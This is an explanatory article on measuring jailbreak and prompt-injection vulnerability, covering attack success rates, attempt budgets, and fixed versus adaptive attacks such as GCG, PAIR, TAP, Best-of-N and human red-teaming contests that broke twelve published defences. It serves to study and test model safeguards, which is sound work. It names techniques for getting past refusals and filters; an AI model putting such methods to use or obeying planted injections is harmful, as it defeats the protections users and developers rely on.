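# Fixed and adaptive attack budgets in jailbreak evaluation: how attempts and difficulty levels change measured vulnerability

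## What an attack success rate counts and what an attack budget is

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as those for malware or help with violence, and many add filters that screen prompts and responses. Researchers test these safeguards by attacking them and usually report the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR depends on the model, the attack, how many tries the attacker had, and what the evaluators chose to count.

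### From a request to a rate

An evaluation begins with a test set, a list of requests that the model should refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 requests, including 200 "standard" ones that need no accompanying document or image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100, spread over ten categories of misuse. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts and sends them to the model being tested, called the target.

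A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model, and it scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) counts a response as a success only if it supplies the information that the request asked for. Refusals fail, and so do irrelevant answers, such as an explanation of how to make a stop sign when the request was for ways to cut one down. Judges make mistakes, and they have more chances to do so when an attacker makes many attempts.

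*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attack success rate (ASR) papers report is the share of the attacker's goals that the attack achieved, where each request in the test set is one goal. The name is misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on each of ten requests and gets exactly one success on six of them. Most papers would report an ASR of 60%, because the attack succeeded on six of the ten requests, although only 6% of the 100 attempts worked.

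The formula that Mazeika and colleagues give averages the judge's verdicts over all the prompts written for a request. With one prompt per request, this gives the same rate as counting the requests on which the attack succeeded, but with ten it would give 6% instead of the 60% above. Another convention scores an attack only by its best template, a ready-made prompt with a slot for the request. If one template works on half the requests and a second works on the other half, the best template scores 50%, while an attacker who can try both scores 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers use the label "Top-1" for both quantities.

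He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, write the number of attempts into the measure itself. Let the test set hold n requests x₁, …, xₙ, let yᵢⱼ be the target's response on attempt j at request i, and let J(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ) be the judge's verdict. The attack success rate with at most k attempts per request is

ASR@k = (1/n) · Σᵢ max{ J(xᵢ, yᵢ₁), …, J(xᵢ, yᵢₖ) }

The maximum is 1 if any of the k attempts succeeds, so the sum counts the requests with at least one success. For a given run of attempts, ASR@k never falls as k grows. The success-budget curve shows ASR@k for every k up to the limit.

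An attacker with up to five attempts on each of three requests might succeed on the first request at attempt 1, on the second at attempt 4, and never on the third. ASR@1 and ASR@3 are then both 33%, and ASR@4 and ASR@5 are both 67%. Most evaluators use a stopping rule that ends work on a request after its first success. This doesn't change the curve, but the attacker here makes 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 attempts instead of 15.

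### Why the rate climbs with the number of attempts

Suppose that every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent failures multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, consider an attack with a success probability of p = 1% per attempt. The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 60%, even though the ninetieth prompt is no more likely to work than the first. Chouldechova and colleagues do the same calculation for 392 attempts, a number they took from a published comparison, and get 98%.

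| Success probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While the success rate is small, it is close to k times p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it. With more attempts the rate rises more slowly, because an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded.

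The formula rests on two assumptions that often fail. Many evaluators set the target model to always pick the most likely next word ("temperature zero"), so repeating a prompt should produce the same response and gain nothing. The value of p can also change between attempts, because an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may be raising it. More generally, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where pⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. Requests also differ in p, so one value rarely describes a whole test set.

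Repeating a request without rewording it can raise the measured attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Their model judge, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, found no successes when each request got a single response. After 100 responses to each request at an ordinary sampling setting, it found at least one success for half of the requests. The researchers also read the responses informally and estimated the share at about 42%.

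### What an attack spends

An attack budget is the limit on the resources an attack may use on each request. Evaluators can set it in attempts (also called target calls, one for each response the target generates), computation, money or time. Some attacks also use a helper model to write or revise prompts, and each use of that model is an attacker call. He et al. count refusals, blocked responses and anything the target generates while an attack is warming up as target calls, and they count ten responses to one batched query as ten calls.

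The simplest attacks use fixed templates. Somebody writes a scenario or an encoding once, and the attacker inserts each request into it. An attacker with eight templates makes at most eight target calls per request, so the success-budget curve is flat after that. Call counts don't include the work of writing the templates.

An attacker can also change a request at random instead of writing each new version. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that sends a request repeatedly, with random changes to its letters and capitals, until one version works or N attempts have been made. Apart from judging, the attack uses only calls to the target model, but it can use a great many. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of that year, the ASR was 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000.

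Other attacks use a helper model to write prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, in which the helper reads the target's response and the judge's verdict and then writes a new prompt. Their standard setting runs 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, so a request can use up to 90 target calls, each with its own call to the helper. On Vicuna, an open model that is easy to jailbreak, PAIR averaged only ten calls per successful request. That average leaves out failed requests, whereas He and colleagues count each failure as using the whole budget. In the example of three requests above, the first method gives 2.5 calls and the second 3.3.

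TAP, which Mehrotra and colleagues built on PAIR, has the helper write several variations at each step, and an evaluator model discards the off-topic ones before they are sent to the target. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP averaged 22.5 target calls per request, compared with 47.1 for PAIR. Without the filtering step, TAP's average rose to 55.4. The savings in target calls require extra calls to the helper and the evaluator.

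*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a gradient search that uses the target's weights to find a string of characters that makes a compliant opening more likely when added to the request. A usual run takes 500 steps and scores 512 candidate strings at each, or 256,000 evaluations for one request. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, to produce one such prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. An evaluator may let the target write only one full response at the end, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The attack then counts as one attempt if the budget is measured in judged responses, although it uses far more computation than 90 rounds of PAIR.

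### What "adaptive" can mean

Papers on jailbreaks use the word "adaptive" for several different things, and an attack can be adaptive in one sense and not in another.

"Adaptive" often means feedback-driven search, in which the attacker uses the target's earlier responses to write the next attempt, as in PAIR and TAP. In a static attack, the attacker writes every prompt before the first query. Best-of-N is closer to static because, although its prompts vary, a refusal leads only to another attempt and doesn't affect what the next prompt says.

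In work on defences, "adaptive" usually describes a defence-aware attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular safeguard under test. Chao and colleagues use the word this way in JailbreakBench. They tested defences by replaying prompts that had worked on the same models without protection, and noted that such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Some of those prompts came from PAIR, so feedback had shaped them, but they were static during the test and nobody had designed them to beat the defence. A template written to get past one known filter, by contrast, is defence-aware even if its wording never changes.

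Some attacks hide the request in a puzzle or code that can be made harder or easier to decode. In an attack with adaptive difficulty, the attacker adjusts this level between attempts, raising it when the model recognises the request and refuses, and lowering it when the model cannot decode the request.

Lastly, a budget can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed budget allows the same maximum number of attempts on every request, although hard requests use more of them if testing stops at the first success. With an adaptive budget, a tester might allow 20 attempts on every request and then 80 more on those where all 20 failed. The result is ASR@100, even if the average number of attempts is much lower, because requests where the attack succeeded within 20 attempts would also count as successes at 100. Reporting it as ASR@20 would overstate how often the attack succeeds within 20 attempts.

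### Attempts and difficulty are separate settings

In a hypothetical example, an attacker disguises one harmful request at three difficulty levels. At level 1, the disguise is simple and the model nearly always detects the harmful request and refuses, so each attempt has a 1% chance of success. At level 2, the model can still decode the request but detects that it is harmful less often, and the chance rises to 5%. At level 3, the model can no longer decode the request, so the chance is zero.

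If attempts are independent, twenty of them give an 18% chance of at least one success at level 1 and a 64% chance at level 2. At level 3, no number of attempts succeeds. Ninety attempts at level 1 reach 60%, close to the result of twenty at level 2, so a reader told only "about 60%" can't tell whether it came from more attempts or a better choice of disguise. An attacker who makes five attempts at level 1 and then fifteen at level 2 reaches 56%. Making more attempts moves the result along a curve whose shape depends on p, while changing the difficulty level can raise or lower p itself.

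### Three views of how to fix the budget

Evaluators disagree about which of these settings to hold constant. Some want to test every model with the same prompts, the same small number of attempts and the same generation settings. Mazeika and colleagues support this with their finding that changing only the response length allowed for the target, which earlier papers had not standardised, could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the simple phrase-matching judges then in use.

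A second camp objects that real attackers watch how the model responds, change their approach and keep trying, so safeguards should be tested against attackers who do the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) takes this position, stating in its subtitle that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks.

Under the equal-cost view, attackers may search however they like, but each gets the same resources. Its supporters disagree about which resource to measure. He et al. count calls to the target model, because every attack that works only through a model's responses must make them and anyone can count them, even on a closed commercial system. Others add up the computation used by all the models involved, which includes helper models but requires an estimate whenever the target's size is secret.

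## The case for testing every model with the same fixed attacks and few attempts

Supporters of fixed conditions mainly want to compare models with one another and with earlier releases. If every model gets the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same judge, any difference in the results comes from the models or from chance. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how results become hard to compare when conditions differ. Two published attacks, QueryAttack and Past-Tense, have reported attack success rates of 82.2% and 88.0%. The six-point gap doesn't show which attack is stronger, because the first figure comes from GPT-4 and AdvBench, a 2023 test set, the second comes from GPT-4o and JailbreakBench, and each team followed its own protocol.

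### What a one-attempt rate estimates

With one attempt per request, the ASR estimates the per-attempt success probability p, averaged over the prompts in the test. The stopping rule and the counting method make no difference, and the judge has fewer chances to make a mistake. The sampling error is also easy to calculate. If the true average is P and the test has n prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is at most √(P(1 − P)/n). For P = 20%, this limit is 4 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.3 points with 1,000.

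Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons even more precise. Suppose model A complies with 30 prompts out of 100 and model B with 20. If each model received its own random prompts, two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. If both models instead received the same 100 prompts, and B complied only where A did, all ten disagreements would favor B. Two equally safe models would produce a split this one-sided only about 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

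Allowing few attempts also keeps the test quick to run. Fang and colleagues note that running time grows with the number of requests multiplied by the attempts allowed on each. Testing 50 models on 100 requests takes 5,000 responses at one attempt each, and up to 450,000 at 90 attempts.

### From fixed test sets to rebuilt attacks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench became the standard tests of 2024. HarmBench gave automated attacks a clearer threat model and scoring method than AdvBench had, and JailbreakBench fixed the test settings so that researchers could track attacks and defences over time. That November, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran HarmBench and four other safety benchmarks on 24 models in *HELM Safety*. They objected that each developer reported a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers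 and evaluators had used on leading models by March 2024.

A fixed collection of attacks soon goes out of date because new attacks keep appearing and someone has to adapt each one by hand before adding it to the benchmark. Jailbreak Foundry automates this work with three language-model agents. A planner reads the paper and any published code and writes a specification. A coder turns the specification into a program that runs on a shared framework. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line and sends the program back for changes, up to a set number of rounds. Fang and colleagues then run the rebuilt attack with the original paper's test set, target model and, where feasible, judge, and compare its ASR with the one in the paper. If the rebuilt attack's ASR is more than 10 points lower, another agent gets one chance to repair the attack. Rebuilding an attack took 28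 minutes on average.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks this way, eight of them from the paper's text alone. On average, the rebuilt ASR was only 0.26 points above the published one, but the individual errors were larger, and overshoots and undershoots cancelled out. Only attacks that fell short got the extra repair, which also raised the average. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points in absolute size. A difference of a few points between two rebuilt attacks may therefore come from the rebuilding.

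Small details in an attack's code can greatly change its result. When agents rebuilt five attacks, their versions averaged 86.3% with access to the original code and 66.5% with only the paper, which often left out default settings and retry rules. Two teams writing their own code from the same paper could therefore get very different rates, which supports sharing one tested program for each attack.

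The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. GPT-5.1's ASR averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 9.1% and completely resisted half of the attacks, but an attack that hides the request in a multi-step decoding task succeeded 82% of the time. A fixed test with one or two attacks could easily rank these models wrongly.

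Which kind of search worked better also depended on the model. Against GPT-5.1, attacks that try independent variations had an average success rate of 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for feedback-driven search. Against GPT-4, feedback-driven search averaged 71.5% and independent variations averaged 45.0%. These averages cover only five independent-variation attacks and six feedback-driven ones, with different disguises and budgets, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback.

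### Unequal budgets in one table

Those runs kept the requests, judge and targets constant, but not the attack budget. Past-Tense, which rewords a request as a question about the past, may try up to 20 rewordings. DeepInception inserts the request into a ready-made scenario and does no search, so any ranking of the two by ASR partly reflects their different budgets.

Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own settings because a common limit might change how an attack works. PAIR, for example, could not use feedback if it had only one attempt. A common limit would also have prevented them from checking the rebuilt attacks against the published results.

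They plotted each attack's ASR against the average number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) it used per request. PAIR and GTA, an attack built on game-theory scenarios, had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR achieved competitive rates with far fewer. The plot shows this difference in token use but doesn't correct for it. Each attack appears as a single point, so a reader can't tell how PAIR would have done with as many tokens as ReNeLLM used. That would require a curve for each attack showing its success rate at different budgets. In their conference slides, Fang et al. call this cost "context, not the claim" and leave the choice of attacks under a budget to future work. He et al., by contrast, give all attacks the same maximum number of calls to the target model.

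The unequal budgets do little harm when comparing models, which is mainly what fixed conditions were for. Two models that face the same attack also face the same limit on attempts, so the table can show which of them resists it better. The table can't be used to judge which of two attacks is more efficient, because their budgets can differ.

### One-attempt rates in current use

The security company Gray Swan publishes one-attempt rates for many of the latest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes one benchmark for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons, each covering 54 models. Both use a mix of single-message and multi-message jailbreaks and report the chance of a "break", or successful attack, within one attempt. Reports from November 2026 give these figures:

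| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It collects attacks through public contests, where people compete for prizes by breaking models whose names they don't know. People therefore develop the attacks through trial and error, even though the benchmark later uses them as a fixed set to test each model.

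The contests also produce break rates, which are easy to confuse with benchmark results. In the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% produced a break, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, managed at least one. Unlike results from a fixed benchmark, contest rates also depend on who attacks which model and how long they persist.

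Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes another index of this kind, which applies the same five evaluations to 56 models. One evaluation checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones. The index also scores models on answering harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

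Models that receive identical prompts can still be tested under different conditions, which can affect their scores. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This is realistic, because a motivated attacker could use the models the same way, but a closed model's score can then include the effect of its developer's filters. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a comparison of 15 models, switching on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 points. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its claude.ai system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. To give every model the same test, evaluators therefore have to specify the setup as well as the prompts.

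### Prompt injection uses the same measure

Developers also run fixed tests for prompt injection, a different kind of attack. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, defines the indirect form as instructions embedded in content that an AI agent retrieves, such as a document or a web page. Someone other than the user plants these instructions, and the user has usually done nothing wrong, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and asks for something the model should refuse. A planted instruction, such as an order to forward a file, may look harmless in itself.

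Evaluators can still report ASR@k for prompt injection by counting scenarios instead of harmful requests. But a prompt-injection rate of 2% and a jailbreak rate of 2% measure different weaknesses, and a low score on one doesn't imply a low score on the other.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, gives results on a fixed benchmark of this kind. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for the older Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%, so Opus 5 was less vulnerable at both budgets.

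The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds 15-attempt figures for two other Anthropic models, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Opus 5 ranks first in these results, but Anthropic helped build the test, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

### Known attacks and low rates

Critics object that developers can train models against any fixed set of attacks, either deliberately or because published prompts end up in the training data. The Jailbreak Foundry results only partly fit this objection. Against GPT-5.1, DeepInception and TAP, both from 2023, never succeeded, while a version of JAIL-CON, from October 2025, succeeded 94% of the time. But AIR, from 2024, succeeded 78% of the time, and AIM, from June 2025, never did, so age can't be the whole explanation. Still, a benchmark with only the two attacks from 2023 would have given GPT-5.1 a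 perfect score.

Supporters of fixed tests can keep the items secret, as Gray Swan does, or keep adding new attacks, as Fang and colleagues propose. Secrecy stops outsiders from repeating the test, and repeatability was one reason for fixing the conditions. New attacks break the comparison with earlier results unless evaluators also rerun the older models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Neither remedy covers defence-aware attacks, which broke seemingly strong defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

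Very low success rates also make models hard to rank. In 1,000 attempts, a model with a true rate of 0.2% yields two successes on average and one with 0.5% yields five, so chance could easily reverse their order. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 6,000 independent attempts on each model, compared with about 40 to distinguish 20% from 50%.

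Raising the limit to 15 attempts makes the percentages larger but doesn't greatly reduce the number of responses needed. Distinguishing 2.0% from 5.5% takes about 460 independent series per model, or up to about 6,900 responses at 15 attempts each. A harder test is a better remedy. TechFeed reports that the new prompt-injection benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated. The problem is less pressing on the jailbreak benchmarks, because Gemini 4 Neon's rate for chemical misuse is still four times that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

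The most serious objection is that a quick test may not predict how a model performs under a longer attack. Cisco found that between single messages and longer conversations, the ASR rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Evaluators can partly address this objection by including fixed multi-message attacks, as Gray Swan does.

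Tests with few attempts have more trouble accounting for persistent attackers. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had attack success rates as high as 92%. Defenders of one-attempt tests can fairly answer that these tests are only meant to compare models, but someone deciding whether to give Opus 4.5 access to their email would also need the 100-attempt result.

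## The case for testing with attackers who adapt and persist

An attacker who fails to get into someone's email can work out which safeguard stopped them, rewrite the attack and try again. They can also practise on their own account first. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. An attacker could therefore make hundreds of attempts while developing an attack, then need only one against each victim. People who favour adaptive testing want evaluators to put in the same effort before attackers do.

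### Why a fixed test gives only a lower bound

Let A be the set of all attacks that a real attacker could carry out within a given budget, and let ASR(a) be the success rate of attack a. The model's worst-case vulnerability is

V = max ASR(a), taken over all a in A

A fixed test measures ASR(a) for the few attacks in the benchmark. Judge errors aside, none of those rates can exceed V, so the test gives a lower bound on V. A measured rate of 1% is compatible with a V of 2% or 95%. Running the same attacks on more requests makes the 1% more precise but doesn't narrow the range of possible values for V.

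Like a fixed benchmark, an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because no evaluator can try every attack. But if the attacker runs the benchmark's attacks and then invents new ones, the bound is at least as high as the benchmark's, because the new attacks can only add to the successes.

### The precedent in image recognition

More than a decade ago, researchers found that slightly altering a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. Many teams published defences, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for instance, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

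*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini and 13 other researchers published in October 2025, draws two lessons from this history. The first is that training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images gave little protection against new ones. Developers made real progress only when they generated fresh attacks against the classifier throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack they had used. The second is that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

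Automated attacks on image classifiers needed little compute and worked better than anything a person could do by hand. Automated attacks on language models have to search through possible wordings, which is slow and unreliable, and skilled people often do better. An evaluator who runs a standard automated attack at its usual settings can therefore miss weaknesses that a person would find.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

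The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, applied these lessons to 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2% on the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, an open-source test of how well AI agents resist prompt injection. Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, while the rest target prompt injection.

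The researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to beat each defence:

- A gradient search, which needs the model's weights. They used it only against RPO.
- A helper model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for prompts that came closer to success. It had 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case.
- A search program in which a helper model rewrites the more promising earlier attempts. It could make up to 800 target calls per scenario.
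- People. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, so they did not try to keep these budgets small and left the question of how small the budgets could be for later work. In their view, a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

| Defence | Approach | Automated attacker | Success rate |
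|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
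| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters inputs | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

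The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, whose figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The gradient search reached 96% against RPO.

Giving the helper model the details of MELON's design raised the search's success rate against that defence from 76% of scenarios to 95%. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of calls before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 calls.

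The results for GPT-5 Mini are the best evidence against relying on static attacks. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have seen no need for a defence and no difference between the seven defences. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, although it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers believe a larger budget would also bring high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

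PIGuard's relatively good results came at a price. With it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, down from 74%.

These results don't show that every possible defence will fail. The researchers left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks would certainly fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The search program also had an advantage against the filters because it had access to each filter's confidence score, which outside attackers often lack.

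The people in the contest had less information, since they didn't know which models they were attacking or whether a defence was in place, but they still beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them within its 800 calls.

That comparison is between many people and a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Several runs of the program might have closed much of the gap, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

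### New attacks, then repeated attacks

Evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, had come to a similar view nine months earlier. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. "Hijacking" here means using indirect prompt injection to make an agent carry out a harmful task.

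Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of tasks from one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments, then tested them on other tasks from the same environment. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The team had set the test tasks aside during development, so the increase can't come from tuning the attacks to those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The red-teamers had found weaknesses in the model itself, which a real attacker could exploit without knowing much about where the agent was running.

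CAISI then tested persistence in a separate experiment, trying the attack 25 times on each of five tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. This increase can't be added to the 81% from the earlier experiment, because the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

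The rise is smaller than one would expect from the 57% success rate. If every attempt on every task had a 57% chance of success, three attempts would give 92%. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly, with attacks succeeding almost at once on some and failing many times on others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task separately because a low success rate on stealing files may matter more than a high one on sending a harmless email.

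### Two hundred attempts on Claude Opus 4.6

Developers now publish results for persistent attackers too. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human ideas, and refines its attack over up to 200 attempts. The table shows how often prompt injection succeeded when the models operated a graphical interface with extended thinking (longer reasoning before each action) switched on.

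| Model | Safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | No | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | 17.3% | 64.3% |

With one attempt and no safeguards, Opus 4.6 looks clearly safer than Opus 4.5, but the difference is gone by the 200th attempt. Safeguards roughly halve Opus 4.6's attack success rate at one attempt but reduce it by only about a quarter at 200. Someone choosing between these models on one-attempt results would overestimate how much the newer model protects them from a determined attacker.

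The 200-attempt rates are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that Anthropic tested 14 attacker goals. If so, 78.6% means that attacks achieved 11 of the 14 goals and the safeguards blocked the other three. One more success would raise the rate by about seven points.

More attempts don't always lead to a successful attack. In coding tasks, Shade failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, even without safeguards, whereas it had reached a 17.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking switched off. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use than in the graphical-interface test, where the scenario was simplified, the agent could always find the planted instruction and the attacker had been optimised against Claude.

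More recent models do better. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the same attackers' true success rate is probably below about 2.3%, since at that rate they would fail in all 129 scenarios only 5% of the time. A more inventive attacker might still succeed. Opus 5 also did very well on the fixed benchmark in its system card, but Anthropic repeats there that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

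### How much adapting adds depends on the model

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides evidence that adapting doesn't always multiply the success rate by the same factor. A constant factor would let evaluators run only a static test and scale up the result. The study tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The attacks included TAP, a tree search guided by feedback, and a one-shot attack that rephrases the request persuasively without using feedback.

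| Model | Tree search | One-shot persuasion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 2.8 |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 1.1 |

Testing Fable 5 with persuasion alone would have suggested that it was almost immune, even though tree search succeeded more than ten times as often. The same test would have given a nearly accurate result for Fable 5.1.

These rates are per attempt, which in this study means one run of an attack. Tree search and persuasion each ran once per request, so the percentages in the table are also shares of requests, though one run of tree search can include several calls to the target model. Franco also tried six static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, on every request for two of the models, so the per-attempt rate for these can understate the share of requests they broke. Against Opus 4.8, the disguises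 succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts. If each success was on a different request, they broke 1.0% of requests, which is six times the published figure but still far fewer than tree search broke.

It isn't clear how much of tree search's lead comes from feedback. Roughly half of its successes against both Fable models came at the first of its three steps, when it had little or no feedback to use. Some of the lead may come from sending several prompts.

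Another reason for Fable 5's low rate under tree search is that it often returned no response. Over the two attacks, it returned a non-empty response only 56% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that the models did answer, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate against both, 9.7% and 10.1%. An attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so the lower overall rate counts in Fable 5's favor. But much of that advantage could disappear if Anthropic made the model respond more often.

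The results for Fable 5.1 need more caution, because Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacker model. Part of the rise from 0.42% to 7.63% under persuasion may have occurred because the newer attacker was more persuasive. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but not its exact size.

### Budgets that grow with hard requests

Requests differ in how much effort they take, and an attacker who adapts can spend more on the stubborn ones. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, built this into an attack called DJA. Like GCG, it searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and it needs the target's weights. When a round of the search makes too little progress, DJA considers more candidate responses, changes its search settings or lengthens the string. On easy requests it stops early. (This is an adaptive budget, not adaptive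 difficulty.)

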